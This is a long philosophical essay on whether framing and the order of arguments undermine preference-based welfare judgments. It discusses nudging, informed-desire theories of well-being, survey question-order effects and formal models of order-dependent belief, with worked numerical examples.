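An analyst who knew exactly how frames distort choices might be able to infer the underlying preference from those choices. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, show that whether this is possible depends on how people make decisions. They examine when choices contain enough information to identify the best nudge, which is a change of frame meant to improve people's choices without restricting them.

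Suppose someone ranks four products c, a, b, d, from best to worst, and takes the first product on a list that is among their top two. They take a if the list shows a before c, and c if it shows c first. Someone who follows the same rule but whose true ranking is a, c, b, d would make the same choices under every possible order, so no set of choices can distinguish the two people. To choose their favorite, the first person needs to see c before a, and the second needs the opposite order. The analyst would therefore have to know a person's preference before choosing the right frame for them.

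Suppose a shopping site shows two products on each of two pages. The customer looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available, and on either page takes the available product they like best. By observing what this customer buys as stock runs out, an analyst can learn how they rank the products on each page. When the first page shows a and b, the analyst learns that the customer prefers a to b and c to d. When it shows a and d, the analyst learns that they prefer a to d and c to b. The customer therefore likes a and c best, and the site should put them on the first page. The analyst can work this out without knowing whether the customer prefers a or c, and could learn that by showing both on the same page.

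The order of the products influences both customers, and an observer could easily mistake one customer for the other. Benkert and Netzer prove that choices can reveal the best frame only if enough of them would also reveal the preference. Some common behaviour, such as always choosing the default of two options, fails this test. Even when behaviour passes, the analyst may need an enormous number of observations and must already know how the person makes decisions. In a statement published by the University of Zurich, Netzer said that whether nudging succeeds depends heavily on how one views the decision-making process, and that current science doesn't settle the matter.

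Bernheim's possible reply is to look for better frames. Someone who always takes the first acceptable item on a list might choose differently if they saw only two items, placed on a screen so that neither had an advantage. If no setting would reveal the supposed preference, he suspects that the theorist has made it up. He imagines an economist who insists that Norman really prefers salad and that habit always stops him from ordering it. If nothing could break the habit, Bernheim sees no reason to think that salad would make Norman better off by Norman's own standards.

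### Whether there is a preference to recover

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as distorted signs of a latent preference, a stable ranking that doesn't depend on the frame. They try to find it by working out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no good reason to believe that such an agent exists.

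Their argument doesn't apply to every framing effect. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, customers who pay too much have clearly made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. There is no similar ranking for an apple and a Mars bar. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers picked snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungry, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of ordering seems to be a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, but that doesn't make the apple the correct choice.

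Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. Otherwise he is just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. If the display works by making the pleasure of eating cake more vivid, it might affect SuperReasoner too. He would know everything about the cake's taste and its effect on his health, but he could not work out from these facts alone how much each should matter to him.

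Defenders of purification don't have to picture a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes, from procedural rationality, roughly the quality of their reasoning. Coherence can then serve as a standard for judging people's preferences without already being present in their minds. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't help to choose between coherent rankings, such as always preferring the certain disease programme and always preferring the gamble.

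Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents the problem as a dilemma for economists who want to respect people's own views of what is good for them. If latent preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against their own better judgment. This is hard to believe of people who make the popular choices in Allais's puzzle. If latent preferences are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. For example, a person might have no desire to read if they already knew everything, but this doesn't show that reading is worthless to them today.

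Thoma instead starts from desires about the features of options. A customer in a cafeteria wants food that is tasty, healthy and cheap, and combines these desires into a preference only when they have to choose. A choice can then be mistaken by the customer's own standards, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because they don't know that it contains no meat. But if one snack is tasty and cheap and another is tasty and healthy, the customer's desires may not be precise enough to make either better. It is then permissible for the customer to choose whichever is at eye level.

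This supports Bernheim and Rangel's approach of keeping both choices when neither rests on a clear mistake. On Thoma's account, there is no complete ranking hidden behind P*. If the customer never chooses liquorice over anything else, wherever it is on the counter, that suggests their desires clearly count against it. But when their choices change with the position of the food, there may be no further fact about which option serves their desires better. Thoma adds that a perfectly rational person might pick one ranking arbitrarily and stick to it, perhaps to stop others from exploiting their inconsistency. That ranking wouldn't show what is better for the actual customer, whose desires are still imprecise.

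Thoma therefore saves P* but gives up on finding a complete preference behind the frames. Applied to the disease problem, Thoma's reply suggests that a student may care both about making sure that 200 people live and about giving all 600 a chance, without any exact rate for trading one against the other. The reply also assumes that the student's basic desires stay the same when the wording changes. Bernheim allows that even people's judgments about what they want for its own sake may depend on context. If reading about deaths strengthens someone's desire to avoid them, rather than just drawing attention to it, their choices under the two wordings don't express one fixed set of desires.

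Thoma also questions whether mistakes should be overruled at all. Economists who defer to people's goals out of respect for their autonomy do so even when those goals might be bad for them. Thoma asks why the same respect shouldn't extend to mistaken beliefs about how to achieve those goals. Few people would object to pulling the pedestrian in London back onto the pavement, but it is harder to justify overruling an investor who has failed a test on compound interest and still insists on making the decision alone.

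## Would complete and vivid information settle the verdict?

Philosophers who define a person's good by informed desire appeal to what the person would want if they knew far more, rather than to what they actually choose. If frames influence people only because they know too little or don't imagine their options vividly enough, complete and vivid information should remove that influence and leave one verdict.

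Nina, a student, is choosing between training as a hospital nurse and training as a tax accountant. She could study statistical tables on pay, hours, injuries and how many people leave each job. She could also watch a film that follows a nurse and an accountant through a working week, or read a memoir by someone retired from each profession. Suppose all of these are accurate, but the tables would make her want to be an accountant and the film would make her want to be a nurse. This difference would not be surprising. Freling (2014) contrasts the abstract data of statistical evidence with the concrete, first-person detail of narrative evidence, and cites a suggestion that narratives have a strong emotional influence on later decisions because they let people relive an event through someone else.

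### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

On the simplest desire theory, nursing is good for Nina if she wants to be a nurse, even if she wants it only because she thinks nurses never work nights. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced her present desires with those that would survive a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading, because Brandt did not mean any actual school of therapy. The person tests a desire by repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or be produced by it, and irrational if it could not survive. Brandt proposed that philosophers ask what people rationally desire instead of what is good.

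Each part of the procedure addresses one way facts can fail to sink in. Nina may read once that nurses work nights and forget it, so she has to repeat the thought. She may accept the sentence without imagining being on her feet at four in the morning, so the thought has to be vivid. The thought will also do little good if it occurs to her only when nursing is far from her mind.

Brandt also knew that a presentation can influence desires without adding facts. His procedure excludes the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Under these rules, Nina's film would lose its famous narrator and probably its music, and the memoirs would lose every sentence that calls a job noble or dull. But the plain footage of a night shift and the tables would remain, and they might still lead her to different preferences.

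Some desires would survive complete information because facts don't affect them. Brandt accepted that a desire learned very firmly in childhood may resist any amount of information, and counted it as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it counts the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers as rational. He suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. If Nina wants to be an accountant only because her parents taught her as a small child to look down on other work, Sennett's category seems to describe her desire better than Brandt's.

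The opposite worry is that enough repetition could wear down almost any desire, including sensible ones. Brandt replied that he had designed the procedure to "keep some touch with reality", so that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, who quotes this reply in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical, so Brandt has not narrowed anything down. Both worries arise because the procedure measures how a desire reacts to a certain kind of exposure. Nina might tire of nursing after picturing it a hundred times, even if she learned nothing that counts against it.

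### Railton's adviser

Information can also change a person so much that their new desires don't suit the person they were before. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving complicated theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

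Peter Railton's 1986 paper "Facts and Values" avoids this difficulty by turning the informed self into an adviser. The test is what Nina would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation while "fully and vividly informed" about herself and her circumstances, and reasoning without mistakes. An adviser who had acquired a taste for expensive wine could see that the actual Nina would hardly notice the difference, and tell her to save her money.

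But the adviser needs some standard for adjusting her own tastes to Nina's situation. Shemmer points out that the adviser might want a life of leisure for herself and hard work for Nina, and this would not make hard work good for Nina. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent towards Nina means wanting what is good for her, which is what Railton was trying to define. Shemmer considers requiring instead that the adviser be able to justify her advice, at least in principle, to someone Nina has good reason to trust. This would rule out perverse advice, but an adviser moved by the film and an adviser moved by the tables could each justify their advice.

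### Velleman's objection

Brandt and Railton both require the information to be vivid, but neither specifies a particular way of representing it. J. David Velleman objects to this omission in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988). His objection applies to Nina's choice as follows.

1. On Brandt's definition, nursing is good for Nina if she would want it after confronting the relevant facts in an ideally vivid way.
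2. A fact can affect her desires only if she represents it somehow, for example in a sentence, a number, an image or a story.
3. The same fact can have many accurate representations. If one nurse in ten injures their back each year, that can be a figure in a table or a scene in which one of ten colleagues can't get up.
4. Different representations of the same fact can affect her desires differently.
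5. So what she would want after confronting the facts may depend on how she represents them, and the definition doesn't specify how.

Velleman concludes that Brandt's definition doesn't settle what is good for a person. Requiring the representation to be ideally vivid doesn't help unless one way of representing the facts is ideal, and Brandt gives no reason to think that one is.

Nina's verdict changes partly because the film and the tables convey different facts. The film shows how a frightened patient looks at a nurse, which no table contains, and the tables show how many nurses leave, which no film of a single week could show. But the objection still applies after she has learned everything in both. She can think of the injury rate as a number or picture the colleague on the floor, and her desire to be a nurse may be weaker while she is picturing the colleague. She has all the facts at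 both moments, so more facts won't help her decide which desire to trust.

Velleman's objection is a more serious problem for a full-information theory than information leakage is. Supplying a missing fact, such as the usual survival rate, can fix leakage, but Velleman's objection concerns someone who already has all the relevant facts.

The amount of Nina's good that Brandt's definition leaves undetermined depends on how often the fourth step holds for someone with complete information, which no experiment can test. The definition gives a clear answer if she would want to be a nurse under every accurate representation, but no answer if her desires change with the medium. Brandt cannot easily choose the medium that "does justice" to nursing, because deciding whether a film exaggerates the job's hardships, or a table understates them, partly means deciding how much those hardships matter.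 He designed the procedure to exclude such value judgments.

### Choosing a representation

Nina might avoid choosing between the tables and the film by using both, along with every other accurate representation, so that no omission could influence her. But some facts have many more striking representations than others. There are endless ways to film a nurse comforting a patient and very few to film an accountant's larger pension, so the patient would appear far more often in a complete collection. Nina would also have to go through the collection in some order, and she could attend to only part of it when deciding. These problems wouldn't matter if all the representations led her to the same verdict, but then she wouldn't have needed a rule for combining them.

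Brandt's wording suggests choosing the most vivid representation, but vividness may not be a single quantity. Langkau (2021), in *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, distinguishes the vividness of a mental image from the vividness of an imaginative experience as a whole. Nina might have a sharp image of a hospital corridor and feel nothing, or have only a blurred image of the ward but feel as if she were working there. Choosing the most vivid representation would then require deciding which of these makes her better informed.

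Vividness also suits some facts better than others. A vivid image of a nurse with an injured back conveys the injury, but not that nine nurses in ten avoid one that year. Nina could picture all ten nurses, but she can't do the same for a risk of one in ten thousand. If she relies on whatever is most vivid, she will probably give too much weight to rare disasters and too little to steady advantages, such as a short commute for forty years. She could try to make each fact vivid in proportion to its importance, but she would first need to know how important each fact is.

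A third possibility is to let Nina choose the medium. Perhaps she distrusts films and wants to decide from the tables, or thinks she can learn little about herself from numbers about other people. Letting her choose fits the spirit of desire-based theories, whose underlying intuition, as Robert Noggle describes it in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, is that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be alien to that person. But her choice may depend on how someone describes the media. She might choose the film if she hears that it shows "what the job is really like", and the tables if she hears that they show "what usually happens". She would then need a neutral description of the media before she could choose one.

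The regress can stop if Nina would choose the tables however the question was worded. She would then have a stable view about how to decide, and respecting it seems reasonable. People who have been misled by their feelings before may well have such views. Others won't, and even a stable preference for tables may come from a wish to avoid hearing about patients who die, in which case choosing the tables can be a way of choosing the verdict.

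### Enoch's question

Calling one representation better than another suggests that it gets something right. In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that this is a problem for anyone who thinks a person's desires make things good for them. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to keep their watch battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be no reason to fix it. Likewise, if nursing is good for Nina because she wants it, Enoch sees no reason to replace her desires with better-informed ones. If her informed desires are a more reliable guide to what is good for her, then something other than those desires makes it good.

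Full-information theories give more plausible results than theories that rely on actual desires. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because one could build many theories to fit our judgments about particular cases, and a theory needs some further reason in its favour. But he allows that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position. Brandt and Railton did this, so Enoch's argument threatens their theories less than it might seem to. Velleman's objection still applies to them. Brandt could revise the definition again and stipulate that the facts must come in tables, but Nina could reasonably ask why she should care about a good defined that way.

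In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers Enoch that there is a different fact for the procedure to get right, which is what an option would actually be like. If Nina wants to be a nurse because she imagines quiet evenings reading to patients, she wants a job that doesn't exist. Informed desires are more truly desires for the option itself. So a procedure that aims to inform her accurately has a purpose even if there is no fact about which career is better for her before she responds.

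Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clear the person's palate between flavours, keep them equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste didn't spoil the first taste. The tester can do all this without knowing which flavour will win or thinking the person ought to like one of them. Enoch rejected the defence in a rejoinder titled *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

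Sobel's answer is also the best reply to Velleman. If Nina's aim is to forecast accurately what each career would be like, she doesn't have to choose a medium by its vividness or its effect on her. The film better shows what a night shift feels like, and the tables better show how many she would work. Using both can correct errors that either alone would leave in her forecast. A film that makes every shift look like an emergency fails by this standard, even if every scene in it really happened.

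The standard works well for ice cream because the taster can have the whole experience in a few seconds. A career lasts decades, so any forecast short enough to use must leave most of it out, and two film-makers could choose different parts to show without either misrepresenting the job. A forecast of what nursing would be like for Nina also leaves out what it would do for other people. She may care how many patients recover because of her, including patients she never sees again, and she couldn't learn that number from any experience of her own. The forecast rules out many bad representations, but it may still leave several good ones that lead her to different verdicts.

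The philosopher Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, gives authority to what people already want for its own sake rather than to idealised desires. He uses information only to find out what would satisfy those existing desires. On this view, the film is evidence about whether nursing would give Nina what she already wants, and any new desire it creates is irrelevant. That would greatly reduce the influence of presentation. But Nina's existing desires to help people and to have a secure income may be too imprecise to settle the choice, like those of Thoma's cafeteria customer.

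### Whether one person can know both lives

A perfect forecast may also be impossible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the full-information approach unworkable. He defended idealisation in 2009 and still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible accounts of well-being, but he admits that he has not answered every objection to them, including his own.

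The 1994 objection starts from how an informed judge could learn about the lives they are comparing. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by Gwern Branwen, sets out its logical structure. If the judge only hears reports about nursing, they may miss information that nobody can get without having the experiences themselves. If the judge instead lives through each life in turn, the first life changes how they experience the second. After forty years as a nurse, Nina would not begin accountancy as a nervous twenty-two-year-old with no other career behind her. Sobel's own example is that no one can experience all of their possible first kisses as first kisses, because only one can be the first.

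Making the judge forget each life before starting the next would keep every experience fresh. But the judge eventually has to remember both lives to compare them, and may value them differently at different times. Nina might find accountancy trivial when she has just finished nursing, and nursing chaotic when she has just finished accountancy. Sobel rejects the idea that some method could combine these judgments into a correct one, because nobody has specified the method. He also rejects the idea that fully informed judges would agree anyway, because having the same information doesn't guarantee having the same desires.

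Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. As Shemmer summarises the argument that Rosati and Sobel share, comparing all the ways of experiencing an event would require someone to occupy conflicting points of view at once. A person who finds hospital work sacred experiences a shift differently from a person who finds it merely useful, and nobody can experience it both ways at once. Rosati also asked why Nina should care what her informed self wants, since she could reply that this person isn't really her. Becoming informed might even give that self character traits that Nina finds repugnant. Rosati was unsure how far this objection goes, because the informed self could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, if she addresses the concerns that made Nina want a wider view.

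In Shemmer's example, the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that her information permits but does not require, and then wants her actual self to convert too. Similarly, living through the two careers might make Nina's adviser devoted to caring for the sick, although another person with the same information could have remained unmoved. If Nina followed her advice, she would be deferring partly to a change in her adviser that the facts didn't require.

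Don Loeb's 1995 objections are more practical. Learning enough about all one's possible lives would take many lifetimes, and judgments about what is good may keep changing as one learns more. Limiting the relevant facts to scientific knowledge at the time would make a person's good depend implausibly on the state of science when they lived.

Defenders reply that the critics demand too much of the judge. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet in practice. Gwern adds that a very powerful mind need not share human limits on memory. Beaulieu, in a 1997 thesis that Gwern summarises, argues that enough memory would let one person appreciate different viewpoints. These replies address lack of capacity better than disagreement. A mind with perfect memory could recall exactly how nursing felt to someone who thought it sacred and to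 someone who didn't, but it would still need a way to decide how much weight to give each memory.

In a 2006 dissertation, Anton Tupa denies that a judge has to take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Knowing facts about the life might be enough, and Tupa doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. If Tupa is right, Nina's adviser could compare the two careers from outside, and the order in which she experienced them wouldn't matter. But she would then have only descriptions to work from, so Velleman's question about how to represent the facts would arise again.

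A theory could require less information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Nina might then need only a realistic sense of two careers, without having to live through every life open to her. This removes most of the requirements that seemed impossible in the arguments of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb. Velleman's objection still applies, because it needs only one fact with two accurate representations that affect her differently.

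Even a realistic sense of both careers may not settle Nina's choice if each career would change what she wants. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would prefer to be unmarried if they got married and to be married if they stayed single. Nina could likewise be certain that she would envy accountants as a nurse and nurses as an accountant. A perfect forecast would include both regrets, but it wouldn't show which future self's preferences she should follow.

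A less ambitious defence accepts that informed judges may disagree. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs, with points to resolve ties and cycles, and thought a ranking could be accurate without being perfectly precise. A commenter on Gwern's post went further, arguing that if some of a person's informed selves would recommend one life and some the other, the two lives are incomparable. This works like Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity rule, with informed selves in place of frames, and its results likewise depend on which ones are included. The commenter counts only the informed selves in the closest possible worlds, but someone still has to decide how close a world must be to count.

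## Does the order of arguments change the conclusion, and can it be averaged out?

Even someone with all the relevant facts has to consider them in some order. In 1948, American pollsters found that the order of two questions could make a large difference to people's answers. One question was whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. The other was whether a communist country such as Russia should do the same for American reporters. Stuart Armstrong quotes the results in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* as evidence that many people's values are not fixed.

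| | Communist reporters asked about first | American reporters asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| Would allow communist reporters | 36% | 73% |
| Would allow American reporters | 66% | 90% |

Armstrong dates the answers to 1950, the year Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley of the National Opinion Research Center published them. If the two groups were alike, at least 37% of people would have answered the question about communist reporters differently if the questions had been asked in the other order.

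Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment about thirty years later and found a smaller effect. Counts given by Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, imply that 57 percent allowed communist reporters when that question came first and 76 percent when it came second. (Smith's table labels the two orders the other way round, which contradicts both his own discussion and the 1948 results.)

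The same counts show that about nine in ten people treated the two kinds of reporter alike, whichever question came first. But the order influenced whether they allowed both or neither. When the question about American reporters came first, 74 percent allowed both and 14 percent allowed neither. When it came second, 57 percent allowed both and 33 percent allowed neither.

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that many experiments found no effect of question order, even when the questions were on closely related subjects. When order does have an effect, it is sometimes because the first question changes how people understand the second. In one British survey, when the question about driving standards came first, 34 percent said that standards had fallen, compared with 27 percent when it followed a question about young drivers. Some people may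 have assumed that the later, general question was only about other drivers.

### When the first argument wins and when the last one does

Psychologists have found both primacy effects, in which earlier information has more influence on a final judgment, and recency effects, in which later information does. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (2025) mentions a well-known case of primacy, in which people think better of someone when a description gives the good traits before the bad ones than when it gives the bad ones first. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, researchers have largely established that the order of two persuasive opinions matters, but they disagree about whether the first or the second has the advantage.

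Timing explains some of the disagreement. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented people with both sides of a civil trial. The first side had the advantage when the second followed immediately and people gave their opinions a week later. When a week separated the two sides and people gave their opinions right after the second, the second side had the advantage, because by then they had forgotten much of the first side's case.

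The effect of order also depends on when people start to form a judgment. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* found that people in spoken surveys were more likely to favour the last answer offered if the question encouraged them to hear all the answers before deciding. Someone who starts judging at once is already leaning towards an answer by the time they hear the last one.

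Recency is common when people read arguments for and against something and combine them. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that it persisted even after training intended to help people understand the task, so it doesn't seem to be simple carelessness. *Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) cites a 1998 study in which medical professionals gave very different estimates of the probability of a disease depending on whether they learned about a physical examination or a laboratory test first.

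### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to explain order effects. In this model, the effect of an argument depends on how strongly the person already believes the conclusion. If someone is almost convinced, another argument in favour can't strengthen their belief much, but an argument against can weaken it a lot.

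Let S be the person's belief before the argument, from 0 (certain that a proposal is bad) to 1 (certain that it is good), and let s be the strength of the argument, also from 0 to 1. If the person updates after each argument, the new belief S′ is

S′ = S + β · s · (1 − S) for an argument in favour

S′ = S − α · s · S for an argument against

The constants β and α measure how sensitive the person is to positive and negative arguments.

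Suppose a person's belief in a proposal starts at 0.5, and they hear one argument for it and one against. Each argument moves their belief 60% of the way from its current value towards 1 or 0. If they hear the argument in favour first, their belief rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If they hear the argument against first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. If they approve of anything above 0.5, they reject the proposal in the first case and approve it in the second.

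If one argument moves a person a share f of the distance to 1 and the other moves them a share g of the distance to 0, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by f × g, whatever the person believed at the start. Here that gap is 0.36. If each argument covers only a tenth of the distance, the gap is 0.01. So in this model order matters most when both sides have strong arguments, which is when people most need to reflect. The 1993 experiments fit this pattern, since recency effects were larger when people's ratings of the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart.

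If both arguments are in favour, the person ends at 0.92 in either order, because each argument removes 60 percent of the remaining doubt. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) points out that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence supports the same side.

The version of the model above always produces recency. Hogarth and Einhorn allow for primacy when people wait until the end to judge short, simple items, because they may anchor on the first item and adjust for the rest as a group. That seems to conflict with the survey result about waiting, although choosing between spoken answers is a different task from weighing evidence. The model is a reasonable summary of many experiments, but it would be unwise to use it to predict how a particular person would respond to a particular pair of arguments.

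### Settling one question before another

In belief-adjustment, arguments raise or lower a person's confidence. Order can also matter because accepting one claim can logically commit a person to another. List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002 working paper, published 2004) describes someone who considers several propositions one at a time. They have an initial disposition on each, meaning the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. If what they have already accepted settles the next proposition, they accept what follows, even against their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition.

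In the 1948 reporter survey, 90 percent accepted p, "Russia should admit American reporters", when it came first, but only 36 percent accepted q, "the United States should admit communist reporters", when it came first. If the groups were alike, at least 54 in every 100 people were disposed to accept p but not q. Suppose one of them would reject q outright but also finds it fair to say that if p, then q. These three dispositions are inconsistent, so the person has to give up the one they consider last.

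| Considered last | Where the person ends |
|---|---|
| q, communist reporters | Admits both kinds of reporter |
| p, American reporters | Admits neither |
| "If p, then q" | Admits American reporters only, and rejects the fairness rule |

The first two rows match what most people in the survey did, if they thought of the fairness rule before answering the second question.

In List's example, a person accepts that young people should be free to decide their own plans after school, and that this would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. They also accept that national service reduces crime, and that this would make it justifiable. They conclude that national service is unjustifiable if they start with the premises about freedom, but justifiable if they start with those about crime. Both arguments are valid and start from premises the person finds plausible.

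List proves that a person can accept a proposition when they consider propositions in one order and accept its negation when they consider them in another if and only if some of their initial dispositions together imply the proposition and others together imply its negation. If their dispositions are consistent, no two orders can lead to contradictory conclusions, but one may lead to a conclusion that another leaves open. For example, someone who accepts p and "if p, then q", but has no inclination on q, will accept q if they consider it last and leave it undecided if they consider it first.

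Order therefore makes no difference to a perfectly logical reasoner, whose dispositions are consistent and already include everything that follows from them. But such a person has little use for arguments of this kind, because there are no implications left to point out. People who still have something to learn from reflection are the ones who may reach different conclusions depending on the order of the arguments. List treats how often individuals are in this position as an open empirical question.

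The order in which a group votes can change its conclusions even if every member is perfectly logical. List describes a government of three people who all oppose a tax rise and all agree that raising spending on education, health and defence together would require one. Each of the three increases has the support of two members. If the government votes on tax first, it rules out a rise, then approves more spending on education and health, and has to turn down the increase for defence. If it votes on tax last, it approves all three increases and is committed to a tax rise that nobody wanted. No voting rule can guarantee that the order won't matter if it treats the members equally, allows them any consistent set of views, and has to settle every proposition. So whoever sets a committee's agenda may be able to choose the result.

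Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the model to wording. They suggest that a frame changes a person's verdict when it leads them to consider background propositions in a different order and their dispositions conflict in the way just described. For example, "saved" might bring one principle to mind first and "die" another. Some wording effects would then be order effects, although the order of someone's thoughts is much harder to observe than the order of questions in a survey.

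### Why order makes no difference to a Bayesian

Order has no effect on an ideal Bayesian who learns a fixed body of evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂

where L₁ says how much more likely the first piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and L₂ says the same of the second piece, given the first. The product is the same whichever piece comes first. A Bayesian who starts at even odds and hears evidence with a ratio of 4 moves to a probability of 0.8, just like the person in the earlier example. If the next piece has a ratio of 1/4, the Bayesian returns to 0.5, where the other person falls to 0.32.

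This result is a good reason to regard many order effects as mistakes. The doctors who saw the same examination and the same test should have reached the same probability. But if the speaker chose the order, the order may be evidence too. Someone who expects an advocate to begin with the best argument can reasonably think less of an argument that comes ninth. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) shows that even a Bayesian model of survey answers can produce order effects if people think beforehand that the two questions are correlated, so that answering one tells them something about the other.

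The comparison is also less helpful when the arguments concern values. An ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of what they believe, so they would learn nothing from an argument that only draws out a consequence. Bayes' theorem is a rule for how evidence should change beliefs about what is true, and it doesn't cover how much an argument should change what someone cares about. A person deciding about national service may know all the facts about crime and still be unsure how much freedom matters.

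### Hearing the arguments again

In the belief-adjustment model, letting the other side speak again doesn't remove the last argument's advantage. If a person repeatedly hears the argument in favour and then the argument against, their belief is 0.32 after the first round, 0.29 after the second, and eventually about 0.286. In the other order, it rises to about 0.714. Repetition therefore widens the gap, and the verdict depends on which side spoke last. Repeating the arguments once in reverse order doesn't remove the gap either. The person ends at 0.65 if the argument in favour came first and at 0.35 if the argument against did.

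These calculations assume that a repeated argument has as much force as it did the first time. Someone who remembers already taking it into account should hardly change their view, so repeating it would do little harm or good. Some evidence suggests that rearranging material can work. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment in which people gave too much weight to the documents they saw first. An interface that reordered the documents to counteract this eliminated the order effect. But designing such an interface requires knowing which position has the advantage, and for arguments that depends on timing and on the task people are given.

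Pausing to take stock after each argument, another possible remedy, can increase the advantage of the second argument. Burns and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, when people rated the first of two arguments before reading the second, the first had less weight in their final rating.

### Going back over earlier steps

List's model assumes that earlier decisions bind later ones. He thinks this suits courts that follow precedent, or governments that would lose credibility by going back on a commitment. A person thinking privately about national service is under no such pressure and can reopen any earlier decision. The opposite rule, in which each new disposition stands and earlier decisions are revised to fit it, would favor whatever came last.

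It would be better to set all the conflicting propositions side by side and give up the one that seems least secure. If the person in the reporter example is most confident of p and least confident in rejecting q, they will admit both kinds of reporter, whatever the order of the questions. This is probably the most promising remedy, and it is close to what philosophers mean by reflection. It also shows the person what they have given up, which they can easily miss when they consider the propositions one at a time.

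The remedy works only if people's confidence doesn't also depend on the order. Someone who has just told a pollster that Russia should admit American reporters may feel surer of it than they would have an hour earlier. The philosophers had years of practice in revising principles and judgments to fit one another, yet their verdicts on trolley problems changed with the order of the cases. The remedy also doesn't help someone who is equally confident in all three propositions.

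### Averaging over orders

Pollsters often deal with order effects by varying the order of questions across respondents, so that no one order dominates the group's results. The same method doesn't work for one person, who can hear an argument for the first time only once. An average for that person would have to combine the verdicts they would have reached in each order, and all but one of these are hypothetical.

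With n arguments there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 120 for five arguments and 3,628,800 for ten. The average can still be estimated from a random sample of orders. It is harder to decide how much weight each order should get. Equal weights, which look fair, would include the half of all orders in which a given rebuttal comes before the argument it answers, and nobody would write a briefing that way. Leaving these orders out is sensible, and so perhaps is giving more weight to orders that are easy to follow. But both choices depend on judgments about what makes a good presentation, and averaging was supposed to make those judgments unnecessary.

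The result of averaging over all orders with equal weights also depends on how one counts the arguments. In the worked example, the average of 0.32 and 0.68 is 0.5, which favours neither side. Suppose we split the argument in favour into two halves, each of which covers about 0.37 of the remaining distance, so that together they still cover 0.6. Of the six possible orders, the argument against comes first in two (ending at 0.68), last in two (0.32) and between the halves in two (0.54). The average is now 0.51, so the person approves the proposal only because we split the argument.

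Averaging works better when one argument is clearly stronger. If the argument in favour covers 0.6 of the distance and the argument against covers 0.5, the two orders end at 0.7 and 0.4, and the average is 0.55. That counts as approval, which seems to reflect the arguments fairly. But one order leads to approval and the other to rejection, so counting verdicts instead of averaging beliefs would give a tie.

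Averaging over all orders may still favour one side. When Burns and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which each argument appeared equally often in first and second place, they found that negative arguments had more influence on later judgments than positive ones. In sequences of up to four arguments, the average rating fell by 0.41 points with each additional argument. Whether an argument is negative can also depend on its wording, since an argument against introducing national service is also an argument for leaving young people free.

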